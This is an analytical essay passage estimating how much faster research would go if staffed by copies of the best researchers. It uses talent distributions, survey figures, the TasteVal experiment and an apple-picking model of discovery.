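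Another thought experiment imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. To them, an ordinary human company would look the way AutomatedCorp looks to us. Unless we have reason to think that returns to talent run out at exactly the human level, we should expect moving above that level to help about as much as moving below it hurts.

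That argument is strongest when everybody's ability rises, including that of the best researchers. As Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge, AutomatedCorp raises its median but gains nobody better than the best person it already had. SlowCorp keeps its median but loses its best people. If a few excellent people supply most of the benefit, losing them would badly hurt SlowCorp, while thousands more like them would add little to AutomatedCorp.

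The table shows how the survey's 6.25 splits under three assumptions. The last row uses made-up figures to illustrate a company that depends heavily on a few people.

| How the best people help | Real company ÷ all-median company | All-best company ÷ real company |
|---|---|---|
| Only through their own work | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Halfway assumption | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| By supplying most of the benefit | 5 | 1.25 |

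Kokotajlo and Lifland's range of 1.25 to 5 covers nearly all of this. The most accurate row probably depends on how an organisation works. German scientists who kept their posts in the 1930s showed no measurable drop in output after losing outstanding colleagues, which favours the top row for university departments, where professors choose their own problems. In an AI company, a few people can decide how hundreds of others spend their time and which experiments get the computers, so the middle row is more plausible there, and even the bottom one is possible.

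### What copies of one person would lose

Replacing everybody with copies of the best researchers is different from raising everybody to their level, because copies share blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that these shared blind spots multiply the pace of research by about 0.25 to 0.95.

| Diversity factor | Speed of a company of copies ÷ real company |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 |
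| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 |

At the pessimistic end, a company of copies would be slower than the mixed company it replaced. The researchers' overall forecast implies a diversity factor of about 0.5. They multiply this by 7 for thinking and working 30 times as fast, 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, and 2.5 for better researchers, to get about 26. Without the diversity factor, the product would be about 52. In their central case, copying the best speeds up research by only about a quarter after allowing for lost variety, and nearly all of the 26 comes from speed and numbers.

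That guess is for AI systems that are mostly copies of one another. A workforce descended from a hundred people would be more varied, at least if several of them worked in each field. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a much milder range, 0.8 to 1, for AI systems that only write code while humans choose the experiments. They seem to expect most of the harm to come from copies all trying the same thing, which fits the theory that variety matters most in the search for new approaches.

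They were encouraged that a different method gave almost the same total, 24. They took the answer from the Forethought interviews about thirty fast copies of every employee, doubled it to convert from overall AI progress to software progress, and multiplied by 2.5 for better researchers. But both methods take the 2.5 from the same eight friends, so the similar totals are no evidence that 2.5 is right. The interview method also doesn't deduct for lost variety, and a diversity factor of 0.5 would reduce its total to 12.

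A third method, multiplying separate guesses together, can easily produce an estimate that is too high. Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned a factor to each way that AI researchers as good as the best humans could speed up the work, including 1.5 to 5 for better research taste. They rejected the product of all the factors, 417, as too high.

### How much does research taste vary?

In December 2025 the same forecasters and their colleagues published a successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It treats research taste as a separate quantity, and one of its inputs is how much more value a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median researcher does. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

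In the model, researchers' taste is lognormally distributed, with a median of 1 and a value of 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile. A researcher with a taste of 3.7 would need about 27 per cent as many experiments as the median researcher to make the same progress. These values imply a σ of 0.42, a 90th percentile of about 1.7 and an average of 1.09. The model uses the average as the taste of the whole company, so replacing everyone with researchers at the 99.9th percentile would multiply the company's taste by 3.4. A simple average gives no extra weight to the people who set a company's direction, and the developers had meant to replace it but ran out of time.

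Survey answers from twelve people also bear on the shape of the curve, rather than its width. In a lognormal distribution, each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, whether measured from the median to the top or from the 90th percentile to the top. The answers fit this closely. The median ratio between the two factors was 1.01 if the respondents had a group of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. Twelve answers are too few to establish the shape of a distribution, but they give no sign that the best researchers are closer together or further apart than a lognormal would predict.

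In this model, taste multiplies the pace of research directly, while extra programmers count only as roughly the square root of their number and still have to wait for computers. Quality therefore sits outside the parallel exponent λ. The eight friends' answer fits this view more easily than it fits the standard equation. If λ is 0.5 and quality is inside the exponent, a 6.25-fold speed-up requires the best staff to be 39 times as productive as the median, which implies a σ of about 1.2 in a company of a thousand.

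With quality outside the exponent, the σ needed is only 0.59. Among established scientists, σ was between about 0.6 and 1 for their records, or 0.4 to 0.7 for the part that copies would inherit if the inherited share *s* is 0.5. The 0.59 falls within the inherited range, and 1.2 is well above it. So either the friends exaggerated, or talent counts for more than the standard equation allows. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for established scientists are based on counts of papers or grants, not the quality of their judgement.

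All of these ratios describe people whom leading AI companies had already hired. If taste varied as much among 10 million researchers, with σ = 0.42, the best hundred would have about 6 times the average taste. But the companies turn away most applicants, so taste should vary more outside them than inside. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at these companies has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. Combined with the survey's 3.25, that would put the best company researchers at 10 to 33 times the worldwide median. They offer no measurements for either figure. They cite the very high pay of top researchers, but a company may pay a great deal for a small advantage over its rivals.

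The answers might also be quite different outside AI. A field that spends most of its effort on routine measurement would presumably gain less from better research taste than AI, where researchers compete for scarce computing time, and mathematics might gain more.

### Measuring taste

It would be better to give many researchers the same problem and compare their results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran nearly this experiment to compare AI models with people. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research. The experts described each experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent wrote everyone's code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Because the agent did all the programming, the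 scores mainly reflect how well people designed experiments and interpreted the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn define taste by efficiency, so someone who reaches a given score in half the processor time has twice the taste. Their main comparison uses only the best human attempt at each problem, so it compares AI models with a top expert, not experts with one another. There were 24 attempts at eight problems, or about three per problem. If experts differed as much as the AI Futures Model assumes, the best of three would typically have only about 1.4 times the taste of the median expert, far below the 3.7 times for a one-in-a-thousand researcher.

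The results for AI models show that the choice of experiments can matter enormously. With the same coding agent doing the work, the best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best experts, while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03 times as much. That is about an 85-fold difference, although models released three years apart surely differ more than professional researchers do.

Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. A good supervisor could teach this habit. To the extent that taste consists of such habits, a society could get some of the benefit of copying its best researchers by training everyone else. Choosing which problem to work on may be harder to teach, and could be where the best researchers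 are furthest ahead, but *TasteVal* doesn't test it.

Each expert made a single attempt, so even a large gap between two experts might be due to luck. Separating luck from skill would require every expert to attempt many problems, at an average cost of about $9,000 per attempt.

Until somebody runs such a trial, estimates of taste depend on researchers' opinions of one another, and researchers often disagree about what good research looks like. Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to score and rank research proposals for a benchmark called TASTE. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Discussing disagreements in pairs and keeping only the confident judgements raised agreement to 68 per cent. An AI model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been more alike in quality than the ideas of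 a star and a median colleague.

Still, if experts find it hard to judge a proposal before anybody has tried it, they probably decide who has good taste partly by whose past projects worked. The survey's 3.25 may therefore partly reflect luck, as citation counts do, though probably less so, because colleagues also see how a person reasons about projects that fail.

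## How much more would copies of the top hundred achieve?

On middling assumptions, a million copies of the hundred best scientists would make progress about three times as fast as a million average researchers. If the copies' shared blind spots are costly, the figure drops to about 1.4 times. These numbers are this reference's own illustration, not a published estimate, and they come from four steps:

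1. Start with the recorded lead. With 10 million researchers and σ = 1, the top hundred have 55 times the average output.
2. Remove the part that copies would not inherit. If the inherited share *s* is 0.5, the lead falls to 8.3.
3. Convert productivity into speed of progress by raising it to the power λ. At λ = 0.5, a lead of 8.3 makes research 2.9 times as fast.
4. Halve the result to allow for lost variety, as the central forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland implies. That leaves 1.4.

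| Inherited share *s* | Productivity ÷ average | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.75 | Halved for lost variety, λ = 0.5 | Halved for lost variety, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole record) | 55 | 7.4 | 20 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Halving is probably too harsh for a workforce with a hundred originals, but it may be about right in a field with only one. In the bottom row, the penalty removes nearly all of the gain, and at λ = 0.5 the copies are slower than the average researchers they replace.

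Lost variety also reduces the hardware savings. At λ = 0.5, losing half the speed has the same effect as losing three-quarters of the workforce. In the middle case, about 120,000 copies could match a million average emulations if variety didn't matter, but with the penalty it would take about 480,000.

Scarce equipment could hold the copies back further. If a third of the time on every project is spent on waiting that nobody can shorten, the middle speed-ups of 2.9 and 4.9 fall to 1.8 and 2.1. This calculation is pessimistic because historical estimates of λ already include some of the waiting.

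An informal poll by Kokotajlo and Lifland gives a rough check for AI research. They asked six AI safety researchers how fast their work would go with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60 per cent of the current speed. They lowered this to 40 per cent for leading AI companies, whose research needs more computing. Researchers who do 8.3 times as much work with the same computers have 12 per cent as much computing power for each piece of work. If research speed follows a power law in computing power, they would make progress 3.6 times as fast under the 40 per cent figure and 5.2 times as fast under the 60 per cent figure. These results are close to the middle row of the table, though they rest on six people's guesses.

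### Which assumption matters most?

The next table starts from the middle case (σ = 1, *s* = 0.5, λ = 0.5) and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the middle case | Productivity lead | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Compare with the median researcher | 11 | 3.3 |
| σ = 0.75 | 5 | 2.2 |
| σ = 1.5 | 22 | 4.7 |
| *s* = 0.25 | 3 | 1.7 |
| *s* = 0.7 | 18 | 4.3 |
| λ = 0.2 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
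| λ = 0.75 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Quality outside the exponent λ | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Choose originals by trial, not by record | 19 | 4.3 |
| Lost variety halves the speed | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| A third of project time is unavoidable waiting | 8.3 | 1.8 |

Moving quality outside the exponent changes the middle case more than any other single change, nearly tripling the answer. So the most important open question is whether eight average researchers can stand in for one who is eight times as good. Of the three quantities the table varies in both directions, λ matters most. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.75 multiplies the speed-up by about 3.2, while raising the inherited share from 0.25 to 0.7 multiplies it by 2.5, and raising σ from 0.75 to 1.5 multiplies it by 2.1.

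Comparing the top hundred with the median researcher instead of the average one makes little difference to the speed-up. It raises their lead in recorded output from 55 times to 90 times, but copies inherit only part of the spread between researchers, which brings the mean and the median closer together, and taking the square root shrinks the remaining gap. The choice matters more in a very unequal field with σ = 1.5, where the speed-up is 4.7 compared with the average researcher and 6.2 compared with the median.

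With σ = 1.5, *s* = 0.7 and λ = 0.75, the copies make progress 23 times as fast. That combination is unlikely. The σ of 1.5 comes from worldwide citations, which reflect fame as well as work, so it should probably be paired with a low inherited share. With σ = 1.5, *s* = 0.25 and λ = 0.5, the copies make progress only 2.2 times as fast, which is less than in the middle case.

### Comparison with the survey

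The eight AI researchers whom Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed thought that a company staffed by its best people would be 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median people. The closest figures here, for the median researcher, are 3.3 at λ = 0.5 and 5.9 at λ = 0.75. They aren't directly comparable with the survey's figure, because the calculation compares the best hundred researchers in the world with the median of all researchers, which should be a much wider gap than the one between a company's best and median people.

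A fairer comparison applies the middle assumptions to a company of a thousand people. The best of them, judged by inherited ability, would be 8.9 times as productive as the median. A company made up of copies of that person would be 3 times as fast as one made up of median people at λ = 0.5, 5.2 times at λ = 0.75, and 8.9 times if quality belongs outside the exponent. Even these figures are likely too high, because people who have all passed the same hiring process probably differ less than researchers in general.

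The survey's figure of 6.25 is about twice the figure for λ = 0.5, so again either the respondents exaggerated or talent matters more than it does in the middle case.

### Problems that only the ablest can solve

If no number of average researchers could solve a problem, the ratio between a star and an average researcher has no upper limit, and the calculation no longer works. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) model a simple version of this situation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They built the model to compare AI agents with human researchers, but it applies to any two groups that differ in which problems they can solve.

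Discoveries are apples on a tree. Stars can reach all of them, while ordinary researchers can reach only the lower ones, which we can suppose are 80 per cent of the total. Suppose also that both groups are equally quick at finding the apples within their reach. On an untouched tree, stars then pick only 1.25 times as fast as ordinary researchers. Their advantage grows as the lower branches empty:

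| Share of low apples already picked | Stars' speed ÷ ordinary researchers' speed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.5 |
| 95% | 6 |
| 99% | 26 |
| All | No limit |

A star's value therefore depends on the state of the field as well as on the star. Ordinary researchers might do nearly as well in a new field, but a few exceptional researchers might make almost all the remaining progress in an old one, where thousands of people have already tried everything within reach.

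Cunningham and Shetty point out that their model leaves out an important possibility, which is that a discovery high on the tree can open up easier ones, as when a new instrument gives a profession years of straightforward work. Easy discoveries would then keep appearing on the lower branches, and ordinary researchers would stay useful for as long as others kept making the difficult ones.

A researcher can also be irreplaceable without being much more productive than others. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something from three of them, and a merely very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they arrive at the same two insights. No number of them can replace the superstar, yet the superstar is only 1.5 times as productive.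 Ten thousand copies of the superstar would likewise arrive at the same three insights.

Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment provides some evidence on how often research depends on a step that only a few people could take. They gave experts open-ended problems in AI research and had an AI model sort the finished solutions by novelty. Of the human solutions, 20 per cent adjusted an existing recipe, 72 per cent combined published components in a new way, and 8 per cent altered a component. None contained an entirely new component. Success in short projects with a clear goal therefore seems to come mostly from choosing well among known methods, though this may not be true of problems that take years.

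Copies of the best humans also can't be more capable than the originals. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a mind at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times as good as top researchers at choosing experiments. If they are right, there are many discoveries that no hundred people could make, however many times they were copied.

### Pure mathematics and laboratory science

A single figure for all of science would obscure large differences between fields, which Jones's model of bottlenecks can illustrate with *s* = 0.5. Suppose σ is 1.5 in pure mathematics, where talent seems to vary most, and 95 per cent of spending goes on people. The copies are then 22 times as productive as the average mathematician, and progress is about 16 times as fast. Now suppose σ is 0.75 in a laboratory science where only 30 per cent of spending goes on people. The copies are 5 times as productive as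 the average researcher there, but progress is only 1.4 times as fast.

These inputs are invented, and the model leaves out duplicated work, so 16 is probably too high. The contrast between the fields is more reliable than either number. Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, expects fields that are only moderately constrained by physical limits to compensate by spending more on equipment, so that innovation slows only a little. That would narrow the contrast where money can buy what is missing, such as more microscopes, but not where the limit is time, as in a five-year clinical trial.

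The value of clear thinking also depends on how predictable experiments are. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025), a draft essay, compares innovation to searching a landscape for high ground. If the height of every point is an independent random draw, thinking can't help anyone choose where to look next, and the only way to go faster is to test more points. If the landscape has some structure, each test gives information about nearby points, and a better thinker needs fewer tests. A chemist screening compounds whose effects follow no known pattern is closer to the random case, so copies of a great chemist might be little better at it than anyone else.

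Much of the variation in the results of AI experiments seems to be predictable. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, measuring errors relative to how much the scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would equal the last gave an average error of 0.61. They also reran 24 of the experiments nine times each, and estimated that chance alone accounts for an error of at least 0.21. Better judgement could therefore remove up to two-thirds of the 0.61 error, and the AI models had already closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. Similar measurements in biology or chemistry would show where copies of the best thinkers would help most.

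### Choosing the wrong hundred

Everything so far assumes that the employer chooses originals by a scientist's whole record or by careful trials. Most other criteria are less closely related to ability. Suppose a criterion has a correlation *r* with the logarithm of inherited productivity. The same reasoning that corrected the multiple for luck gives the lead of the chosen hundred over the average researcher as

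Φ(*r* × √*s* × σ − *z*) / *p*

where *p* is again the fraction of researchers chosen and *z* the matching cutoff. A perfect trial has *r* = 1, and choosing by record has *r* = √*s*, or about 0.7 in the middle case.

| Correlation *r* with inherited productivity | Productivity ÷ average | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect trial) | 19 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 (whole record) | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
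| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0 (lottery) | 1 | 1 |

Pay may exaggerate how much more top researchers achieve, even though companies have strong reasons to set it accurately. According to Epoch AI, superstar researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps more than a hundred times as much as an average postdoc in the field. But as Rosen explained, small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay, and at these companies one person's work can reach a billion users. Epoch AI concludes that if this explains much of the pay gap, simulating top researchers would speed up research much less than their salaries suggest.

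Some of what companies pay top researchers for would also lose its value if the researchers were copied. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run. Every copy would know these results too, but a society that owned all the copies would need to learn each result only once. Many top researchers also manage teams, and a workforce of a million needs a limited number of managers.

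A few bad choices would not ruin the plan. If half of the hundred were no better than average, the workforce's lead would fall from 8.3 to about 4.7, and the speed-up from 2.9 to 2.2. The employer could then replace their copies with more copies of the others, much faster than a university can replace its professors. But in some kinds of work the mistake would be hard to notice. An employer can spot a poor technician within weeks, while a mathematician who has made no progress in five years may be on the wrong track or close to a great result.

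### Routine work

Much research consists of careful measurement, data cleaning and maintenance, at which a top scientist may be hardly better than a competent colleague. Pay differences give a rough idea of how much less productivity might vary in such work. Epoch AI reports that actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4. If productivity at routine research varied as much as truck drivers' pay and followed a lognormal distribution, σ would be about 0.26. The best hundred of 10 million people would then have only 3.1 times the average recorded output, and with *s* = 0.5 their copies would be 1.8 times as productive as the average worker.

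That would still be useful, since it would cut the hardware needed for this work by more than 40 per cent. But an employer wouldn't need to search the whole world for it. Testing a hundred candidates and copying the best one would produce a worker about 1.6 times as productive as the average. Repeating the test with ten different groups of a hundred would produce ten originals of about the same quality and reduce the risk that all the copies make the same mistake.

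Whether to use ordinary workers depends on what the stars cost. If both cost the same per hour, there is no reason to use the less able. But suppose the originals charge for the use of their brains, making their copies twice as expensive. In the apple-picking example, where ordinary researchers can reach 80 per cent of the apples, they are better value at first because each pound buys twice as much of their time. Let *u* be the share of low apples still on the tree. For each pound spent, ordinary researchers pick at a rate proportional to 2 × 0.8*u*, and stars at a rate proportional to 0.8*u* + 0.2. These rates are equal when *u* is 0.25, so the cheapest plan is to have ordinary researchers pick three-quarters of the apples within their reach, then use stars for the rest.
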